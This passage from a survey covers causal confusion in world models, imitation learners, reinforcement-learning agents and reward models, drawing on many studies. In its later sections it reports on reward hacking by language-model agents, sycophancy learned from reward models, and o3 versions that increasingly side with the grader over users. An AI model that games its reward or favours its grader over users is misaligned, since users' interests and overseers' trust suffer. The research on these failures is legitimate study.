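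For models that work from images, Resani and Shi used a control trained on both runs but not on the difference between them. Training on the difference lowered the error in predicted effects by 28.4% on Push-T. On a simulated robot-pushing task with altered masses and friction, it lowered that error by about 20%, but ordinary forecasts became about 50% less accurate. Adding the new loss to an already trained network avoided this drop in accuracy and still lowered the error in predicted effects by 13%. The method needs a simulator that can restore a state exactly, so such pairs of runs can't be collected on a real road or in a hospital.

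### Errors from a hidden cause

Making forecasts depend more on the action does not help if the recorded action is a clue to something hidden. When the hospital's records leave out severity, the recovery and line-up methods would reward a network for preserving the link between drug and outcome even if the drug had no effect. Simulator experiments avoid this problem as long as the choice of action doesn't depend on anything hidden from the model.

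Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, calculate how large the resulting error must be. Fix the visible state and the action. Let f be the best forecast that recordings allow, and let m be the true average outcome Y when an agent sets the action. The expected squared error under intervention splits in two:

E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (m − f)²

The first term on the right is noise that no predictor can remove. The second comes from confounding, and more recordings don't shrink it. In a linear model, suppose the hidden variable affects the outcome with strength γ through a matrix V, and its expected value differs by μ between cases where the action was seen and cases where someone set it. Then

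error ≥ γ² ‖Vμ‖²

In Lopez-Paz's simulation, y is 2 when x is observed to be 1 but averages 1 when x is set to 1, so a forecast based on observation is too high by 1 when x is set, and its mean squared error is at least 1. When one part of a system feeds into another, this bias passes along the causal links and may grow, shrink or cancel out.

In Song and Cai's synthetic tests, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model given the correct causal structure stayed at 0.040. The gap also widened with longer forecasts, from 1.259 to 4.764. It changed less regularly with longer causal chains, from 3.392 at depth 1 to 3.314 at depth 6 and 4.239 at depth 8.

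These tests confirm the size of the problem, but an agent still has to find the causal structure. Song and Cai prove that the probability of missing any real link is at most

|E| exp(−Nqr)

where |E| is the number of real links, N the smallest number of trials for any link, q the lowest chance that the relevant action takes place, and r the lowest chance that its effect is noticeable. If an agent never takes some action, q is zero and the guarantee disappears, so action support matters here too. The bound also covers only missed links, not false ones.

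They then tested language-model agents that use tools. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text. Their system, Causal Compose, infers links between parts of the environment from the effects of executed actions. It can also check an action's prerequisites and have the agent revise the action. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

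| | No world model | Observational world model | Given the true causal graph | Causal Compose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 38.1 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.2 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| ALFWorld | 41.8 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 49.6 |

In two of the three settings, using an observational world model was worse than using none. However, it's hard to attribute the gains to removing confounding. Causal Compose beat the agent that had the true graph, so something besides correct structure must have helped. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised that agent's success from 45% to 75%. Song and Cai describe agent results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings.

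### Does having an action input settle the matter?

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that world models have a built-in advantage over language models. They write that because the transition function takes the action as an explicit input, its alignment with the interventional distribution is "present by construction rather than by emergence".

This is right about the form of the question, since a planner can hold the state fixed, change the action and read off a new forecast. But the network may give the action almost no weight, as at the red light, or use it as a clue to a hidden cause, as with the police officer, even though its architecture is the same as a correct model's. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge this in their next paragraph, where they write that a world model trained only on passive data "may still learn spurious correlations",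 and that causal reasoning also depends on enough interventional signals in training. The advantage therefore depends on the data as well as the design, and the architecture alone does not guarantee it.

Their own experiment does not test the stronger claim. In a game they invented, reinforcement-learning agents won about 79% of the time and language models 11%. But the agents trained in a simulator compiled from the game's written rules, not in a network fitted to logs of other players' moves.

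## Why do imitators copy the wrong causes?

An imitator learns to predict an expert's actions, so it can mistake what causes them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when it sees the light. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until it brakes. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out drives well, even though it has less information.

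In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. But if someone switched the bulb on by hand, the driver would brake no more often than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) is the driver's ordinary rate of braking. The policy relies on the light, so it suffers from causal confusion, which means relying on something that accompanied the right choice in training but did not cause it.

### Adding the previous action

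To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five tasks: MountainCar (driving an underpowered car out of a valley), Hopper (controlling a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the digit.

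All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they acted on their own, the networks that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action predicted held-out moves better but played worse.

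The same pattern had appeared in a driving simulator based on the game Grand Theft Auto V, where Dequan Wang and colleagues compared policies with and without the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the policy without it.

Statistical tests on the recordings did not identify the true causes. In MountainCar, the car's position and velocity cause the expert's action, and the previous action does not. But the previous state and action together determine the current position and velocity, so the current state adds almost no information. Given the previous state and action, the two true causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the irrelevant input carried 0.027.

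De Haan and colleagues therefore turned to experiments. Each of the input's n features may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They trained a single network to represent a policy for every graph by hiding a random set of features at each training step and marking in its input which ones were hidden. To choose among the policies, they either ran some and recorded the total reward, or asked the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagreed most. They used linear regression to estimate how much each feature helped, so they didn't have to try every graph.

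On MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of trial runs brought the score close to that of the network without the previous action, and the method identified the true causes. Trial runs also helped on all three Atari games, but querying the expert did not work there. The method needs features that separate causes from everything else. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the score after trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the score after expert queries from −140 to −165 (closer to zero is better).

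### Cars that stay stopped and robots that repeat themselves

Misleading features can occur in training data without anyone adding them. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) described one, which they named the inertia problem, in ordinary driving data from the CARLA simulator. A car waiting at a red light stays still for many frames in a row, so in the recordings a low speed goes with not accelerating. An imitator that receives its own speed as input can learn that a stopped car should stay stopped.

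They trained their best network on either 10 or 100 hours of driving in one town. The table gives the results on empty roads, as percentages of trips.

| Test condition | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.33 | 96.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Training town, new weather | 98.67 | 98.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| New town, training weather | 66.00 | 72.33 | 12.67 | 7.67 |
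| New town, new weather | 90.67 | 55.33 | 4.00 | 42.00 |

In the last row, ten times more data made an occasional failure common. The extra data slightly helped in the new town under familiar weather, so it isn't always harmful. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm to recordings that grew longer without becoming much more varied. As a partial remedy, they also trained their network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which pushes it to detect visual signs of motion. With 10 hours of data, this raised success in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

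Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a broader version, the copycat problem, in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. An imitator that sees two consecutive frames can often work out the expert's last action and repeat it. Suppose a recording has 100 steps of waiting at a red light and then 100 steps of driving. Repeating the previous action is right on 198 of the 199 steps that have a previous action, or 99.5%. It is wrong only when the light turns green, so a car that follows this rule never starts moving.

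They tested imitators on six simulated robots and hid the robots' velocities, so that an imitator could not act well from a single frame. The table shows the average reward on three of the robots. The DAgger algorithm lets the imitator act, collects the actions the expert would have taken in the states the imitator reached, and retrains the imitator on them.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
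|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator with one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Imitator with two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two frames, Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| De Haan and colleagues' method | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The second frame helped on five of the six robots, so extra information did not usually make these imitators worse. But they used it badly. On every robot, past actions predicted the next action more accurately for the imitator than for the expert. De Haan and colleagues' method did poorly on these robots, probably because it could not separate their inputs into distinct features.

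Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, while training the imitator to prevent that recovery. The second network also receives the correct current action, so the imitator has no reason to discard information that the two actions share. On Hopper, a version using only this technique had about ten times the plain imitator's error on held-out demonstrations (0.00948 against 0.00089) but earned more than twice its reward (683 against 293).

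Anyone choosing between these two imitators by held-out error would pick the worse one. In a held-out demonstration, the expert chose the previous action based on what they saw, so copying it works. Once the imitator is in control, the previous action is its own and may reflect only an earlier mistake. Held-out error measures a relationship observed while the expert was acting, and deployment replaces the expert with the imitator.

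### Is the problem really about causes?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, think the causal diagnosis is mistaken. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the supposed confounder is the previous state and action, and the imitator can observe all the variables involved. In that case

P(aₜ | do(sₜ)) = P(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is everything the imitator sees at time t and aₜ is the expert's action. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, plain imitation would therefore learn the right policy. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift, meaning that the imitator meets different inputs in use from those in training. Its own errors drive the shift. A car that brakes by mistake sees "I was braking" at the next step, brakes again, and moves further from anything the expert recorded.

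Small errors can then add up quickly. Suppose a task has T steps and the imitator makes a mistake on a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. In the worst case, plain imitation makes about T²ε mistakes, while DAgger can keep this near Tε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, plain imitation would make about 100 mistakes, one at every step, and DAgger about one in total.

The argument depends on which situations the recordings cover. In the dashboard example, the informative moments are those when the driver has just decided to brake and the light is still off. A network can learn that the light is irrelevant if the recordings contain enough of these moments, but the formula does not help if they contain none.

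The two diagnoses lead to different advice.

| Diagnosis | More demonstrations of the same kind | Asking the expert during use |
|---|---|---|
| Several causal explanations fit the data | Unreliable, because they may all fit the new data too | A few well-chosen questions can separate them |
| Covariate shift, and the network can represent the expert's policy | Enough | Unnecessary |
| Covariate shift, the network can't match the expert, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state | Not enough, though a simulator can correct the shift | Works, but unnecessary |
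| Covariate shift, the network can't match the expert, and the expert never visits some states | Not enough | Necessary |

For the third case, Spencer and colleagues propose running the imitator in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then giving more weight to the expert's demonstrations in those states. They prove that this can keep the number of mistakes near Tε, but their experiments did not test it. Plain imitation already came close to the expert on most of the seven standard benchmarks, leaving little room for improvement. They also report that de Haan and colleagues' experiments gave reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. They concede that imitation would fail even with infinite data if the expert was influenced by something the imitator cannot see.

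More data does not always fix an imitator's failures. Park and Levine (2026) came close to testing the infinite-data case in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They wrote programs that can generate unlimited demonstrations by moving a simulated robot arm along smooth, varied paths, somewhat as people do. On two tasks, imitators that chose one action at a time almost always failed despite the unlimited data, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, did far better.

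This doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, because the demonstrations don't meet their conditions for imitation to succeed. The demonstrations follow narrow paths, so they miss many states. They also follow a route that the program drew at random beforehand and that the current state doesn't fully reveal, which is close to the hidden cause that Spencer and colleagues concede would make imitation fail. Park and Levine also cite evidence that compounding errors aren't the whole explanation. Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy choosing a new action at every step, but from a slightly out-of-date state, could match one that commits to several actions.

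In another of Park and Levine's experiments, imitators trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than imitators trained on 10,000 from the same source. The gap remained when the networks were four times larger. Uneven data can't explain this gap, though it might explain Codevilla and colleagues' result. Park and Levine suggest that a network that overfits may stay closer to a recorded path, but they have no definitive answer.

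Both camps agree that the problem starts when the imitator's own choices affect what it sees. For someone deciding whether to collect more recordings, which camp is right matters less than whether the data cover the states the imitator will reach and whether the expert knew something the imitator doesn't.

### Robots that guess the instruction from the scene

In current robots, the neglected cause is often the user's instruction. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. People usually collect training data for these models by repeating one task in one scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a robot can learn to open the cabinet from the images alone and ignore the instruction.

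Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this with a bound. Let ℓ be the instruction, a the action and v the image. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Once the image is known, the action and the instruction can reveal no more about each other than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If each scene has only one instruction, both quantities are zero. With two equally likely instructions per scene, the limit is one bit. When the uncertainty is low, a network can still use the instruction, but doing so barely improves its prediction of the action.

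To test how well a model could perform the tasks from images alone, they trained one model with instructions and another without them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

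Goal is the only part where the same scene appears with several different tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the other three parts hardly test whether a robot uses its instructions. The full model's 97.4% on Goal shows that it does use language when training makes it necessary.

A more direct test is to give a trained robot the wrong instruction. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, did this with Fast-WAM, a world-action model. They either swapped in an instruction from another task or replaced the camera feed with video from an unrelated episode. These are the percentages of episodes in which the robot still completed the scene's original task:

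| | Correct inputs | Wrong instruction | Wrong video |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (two-armed tasks), clean scenes | 92.16 | 31.30 | 2.00 |
| RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 91.94 | 25.10 | 1.50 |
| LIBERO Long | 94.00 | 30.50 | 0.00 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.50 | 24.00 | 0.00 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.50 | 64.00 | 0.00 |
| LIBERO Goal | 96.50 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

When the instruction named a different task, the robot did the usual one anyway in nearly two thirds of episodes on LIBERO Object. Zhan and colleagues point out that the instruction still matters, since the wrong one lowered success in every suite. It mattered most on LIBERO Goal, where the scene alone does not determine the task.

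In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones that started from the same scenes. The success rate was 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, the robot succeeded 29.3% of the time. When the instruction named a different place to put the object, the robot failed in all 260 attempts. Failure alone doesn't show that a robot ignored the instruction, because it might lack the skill. Together with Zhan and colleagues' results, though, these failures suggest that a user who wants to redirect such a robot has much less control than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

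The obvious remedy is to train on varied instructions for the same scene, but so far this has worked only on a small scale. When Hou and Zhao trained the model on one new task, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, though it could have achieved this by memorising the task. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they trained it on the same five and all 40 originals, success on the new tasks was only 4%.

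### When the shortcut is an exact solution

In these cases, varied enough data could in principle favour the right policy. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that no amount of data rules out. A large robot model stays fixed, and a small helper network learns to correct it from moments when a person takes over. Let b be the movement the large model proposes, h the movement the person makes, x what the helper sees, and Δ the correction it adds to b. The helper trains to match h − b, so its error is

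Δ(x, b) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(x, b)] − h

The right side is the error of a policy that tries to copy the person directly. If the helper takes b as an input, every such policy f corresponds to a correction f − b, so learning the correction and copying the person are the same problem.

Suppose the large model proposes moving the gripper 5 cm and the person moves it 2 cm, so the right correction is −3 cm. The helper can get this by subtracting the proposed 5 from the person's 2, which cancels the proposal. It then has to predict the person's 2 cm movement from the images, with only a few takeovers to learn from, in situations where the far larger model failed.

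Guo and colleagues' solution is to give the helper only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model succeeded in 57.5% of trials alone, 95.0% with this helper and 40.0% with a helper that received the full proposal. There were few trials. With the second helper, the pads covered an average of 50.9% of their targets, compared with 39.3% with the large model alone, so that helper had learned something.

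The theorem's practical implications are more limited than they first appear. With enough takeovers, a helper that copied the person outright would also work well, so scarce data is still part of the problem. Withholding b also doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the large model computes b largely from images that the helper also sees, and a big enough helper could learn to reconstruct b from them.

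### Who supplies the causal knowledge

Several of these remedies depend on a designer who knows which input is misleading, or which one matters. Wen and colleagues single out the previous action, and Guo and colleagues withhold the proposal. Lian and colleagues instead focus on an input that matters, the instruction. They train the robot's representation of its action to make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone, which raised success on unfamiliar scenes from 55.2% to 66.5%. Knowing which input is misleading isn't always enough. When Wen and colleagues randomly blanked out the earlier frame during training, reward on Hopper fell from 293 to 223.

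Demonstrators could supply some of this knowledge themselves. They could mark the features that guided them, or an eye tracker could record where they looked, and training could then discourage the model from relying on the rest of the image. Marking gives more information, but it takes more effort and depends on people knowing why they acted. Gaze is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a driver may glance at the dashboard for reasons unrelated to braking, or notice a pedestrian without looking directly at them.

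Experimenters who control the starting state can randomize it, which breaks its link with the task. This works well for features such as the layout of a table. It helps less with the copycat problem, because the previous action changes at every step and is always chosen by the expert.

People can correct a system during use without knowing why it went wrong, but this takes their time, and the results depend on how the system learns from the corrections. Guo and colleagues spent two hours taking over from a real robot whenever it made a mistake plugging connectors into sockets. Adding those corrections to the training data and retraining the large model raised success from 10.0% to 20.0%, while training the small helper on two hours of takeovers raised it to 53.3%, over 30 trials.

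## Does learning by trial and error remove the confusion?

A reinforcement learner tries actions itself instead of copying someone else's, which removes one source of error. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses the example of a hockey player whose health affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. If healthy players shoot more often, a coach who can't see injuries will overrate shooting, because most of the recorded shots came from healthy players. A player who learns from their own shots can take their health into account.

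An agent that learns from its own exploration chooses its actions based on its observations and some randomness. If its predictions use the same observations, no hidden variable confounds them. Confounding could return if, for example, the policy remembered earlier images but the predictor received only the current one.

An agent that chooses its own actions still can't set every feature of its surroundings. Suppose a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a game's levels. A rule that rewards touching the coin and a rule that rewards reaching the end would give the same reward for every possible sequence of actions, so the agent can't tell them apart however much it explores. It can learn exactly how much reward it will get for running right in these levels and still have no evidence about what would happen if someone moved the coin.

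### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game where the only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which is when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

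The score alone can be mistaken for partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent also did not seek out the coin, so it probably collected most of its coins in passing.

Varied training levels help here, as they did for the digit networks. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first put cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

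The researchers also looked inside the CoinRun agent, which had two parts: an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the end wall. Yet when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran on through it all 114 times it got there, so anyone who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would have been wrong.

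Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, calculate how rare the levels that distinguish a wrong goal from the intended one must be for the wrong goal to survive training. The total reward for each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can pass as fully trained. For instance, if the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, ignoring the coin lowers the average score by at most 0.001.

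Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best achievable score. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary picks levels with the coin out of place, so those levels are no longer rare. They prove that, with an ideal adversary, the agent's average score stays within ε of the best for any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The method requires a simulator that can generate the informative levels and a reward that is correct in them.

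### When the agent could find out but doesn't

If the agent could push the coin away from the wall, it could find out which rule earns reward by pushing the coin once and then running to the end. But an agent that already collects every coin gains nothing from this experiment in training, so it may never try it.

*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang et al., 2021) showed that too little exploration can cause causal confusion even in agents that learn from their own actions. This includes agents trained with algorithms that have "PAC-MDP" guarantees, which limit how many steps an agent is likely to spend acting noticeably worse than the best policy. These guarantees concern reward in the training environment, so an agent can meet them without testing explanations that make no difference there. The paper also introduced an exploration strategy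 that tests causal hypotheses by interacting with the environment, and this strategy avoided confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks.

Agents that start out competent may explore even less. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned a set of small grid-world safety tests into text, with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the reward and the score in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Because the models were already fairly capable, they settled on locally rewarding strategies before finding safer ones. Prompting them to explore did not solve the problem.

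### Which feature wins

When two features always go together, the reward doesn't determine which one an agent will pursue, and agents in different experiments have favoured different features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

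The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs held back from the scoring. Agents still valued features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. The last reward an agent trained on is therefore not enough to predict its goal, at least in these mazes.

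Language-model agents also learn such shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which code is useful, and added an irrelevant cue to every factual question. They then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched, in per cent.

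| Cue | DeepMath problems, without → with cue | GSM8K problems, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index entry | 2.7 → 22.6 | 0.9 → 40.1 |
| Label reading "reference" | 1.8 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 21.3 |
| Instruction to put the answer inside tags | 1.7 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 9.5 |

The agent could try answering a factual question without searching, but it never saw a factual question without the cue. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, so a test that checked only final answers would barely have revealed the useless searches.

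Correlation in the training data was not enough to create the shortcut. When Yang and colleagues attached code-related cues to the maths problems, the agent did not learn to run Python on factual questions containing those cues. They suggest this is because training had improved its factual answers but hardly its maths. The cues' meaning also mattered, since code-related cues attached to factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. The researchers removed the search shortcut by having another language model judge each tool call and deducting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on maths problems with the cue then fell to 0.3% or less. This works because the judge supplies the missing information about what the tool is for.

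Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how unrewarded habits spread. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more probable. Agreement rises to 44%, and the covariance is 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04. The covariance is the same whether the step favoured these answers because they agreed with the hint or because the hints happened to be right.

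The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with hints of varying accuracy, rewarding only correct answers. They then measured how much wrong hints swayed its answers, and the formula closely matched the change. But the formula holds exactly for traits of this sort, so the match mainly confirms that their sampling was good enough. The formula also requires the model's probabilities after the training step, so it can't forecast a trait before training.

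Pleasing the grader and doing what the user wants are another pair of goals that usually coincide. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one style of code, and the model starts to use that style. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore trained models on synthetic documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and later versions sided more with the grader. Unlike the coin and the wall, these two goals do not earn equally when they part, because the reward always follows the grader. (Whether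 such a model would go further and alter the grading is the subject of a later section.)

### Asking for a high score

Some agents learn from recorded attempts to predict which action accompanied a given total reward, or return. The designer then asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action it predicts. This can fail even if the recorded actions were random and nothing is hidden.

Suppose a gamble pays +5 or −15 with equal chance, and the alternative is a certain +1. The gamble's average is

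0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−15) = −5

Let half the recordings be gambles. Only gambles ever return 5, so

P(gamble | return 5) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

An agent asked for a return of 5 will therefore always gamble, and will average 6 points less than it would by taking the certain +1. The recordings give the correct interventional prediction that gambling leads to +5 half the time. The error comes from selecting the attempts that ended well, which leaves out the identical gambles that lost. The world-action model that always predicted a recovery for the hospital's patients had the same error.

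Asking for less does not always help. In a similar task in Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), *You Can't Count on Luck*, a second gamble sometimes paid 1. A third of the attempts that returned 1 came from that gamble, which averaged −2.5, so an agent asked for 1 averaged

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent of this type can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an attempt reached the target would not change how we predict the environment responds to each action. A target return of 5 fails this test because the gamble won in every attempt that returned 5.

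A fix called ESPER sorts recorded attempts into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. It labels each attempt with its group's average return and trains the agent on those labels. Winning and losing gambles then both get the label −5, and an agent asked for a return of 1 takes the certain payment. ESPER raised the best average return on a gambling task from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.0, and the success rate in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 from 57% to 81%. Giving the original method twenty times more 2048 data had made no difference.

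An established method that estimates the average return of each action also scored 1.0 on the gambling task, but only 70% on 2048. However, ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### Reward models that learn from comparisons

So far the reward itself has been correct, but for many tasks nobody can write one down. Developers instead show people pairs of attempts and train a reward model to predict which they prefer. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers attempt B to attempt A is

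P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the learned reward, added up over the attempt. An agent then learns by trial and error to maximise r.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a known reward instead of asking people, which let them check the result. Each reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons.

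| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one, so the agents had successfully maximised the wrong reward. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far higher than any in that data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. Nearly all the training attempts had approached from the front, so the model had learned to reward a lower *signed* distance to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

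Trial and error makes the confusion worse here. The comparisons show which features accompany good attempts, but the agent sets those features itself and searches for the values the model scores highest. That search takes the agent away from the data on which the model was accurate.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Irrelevant inputs. Removing features such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which does matter.
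- Noisy preferences. Simulated users who sometimes chose at random, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs of bad attempts or made mistakes all led to worse policies. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, and a model with 99.5% validation accuracy could produce a worse policy than one with 98.5%.
- Missing information. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. With the true reward, an agent that couldn't see the food either still succeeded 99.0% of the time.
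- Size. Larger reward models did not reliably lead to better policies.
- Complicated causes. The itch-scratching reward depended on a particular combination of contact, movement and force. More data and larger models didn't help, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that stated whether a scratch had occurred.

They also tried penalising the agent for straying from the training data, and performance got even worse.

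### Causal reward models for language models

In language models, the equivalent of the spinning arm is a long, flattering or overconfident answer. One approach is to require that the reward stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models this way and reports less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), less discrimination, and less bias from length and irrelevant concepts, on both synthetic and real data.

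*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that should not. Its rewards were much less sensitive to length and sycophancy than those of strong baselines. On mathematical reasoning, the baselines had a marked bias against long answers, so simply penalising length would have worsened that bias.

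In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct the user's request from the answer alone, and use its error to guide the reward model, so they don't have to list the shortcuts. Padding and flattery fit almost any question, so they reveal little about which one the user asked. Across tests of maths, helpfulness and safety, the decoder picked the shorter and less sycophantic answer with 87.7% accuracy. That figure measures the decoder rather than the full system, and it counts brevity as correct. Better evidence comes from a test in which the full system chose the best of several answers. Its choices won more comparisons after adjustment for length, and they were also shorter.

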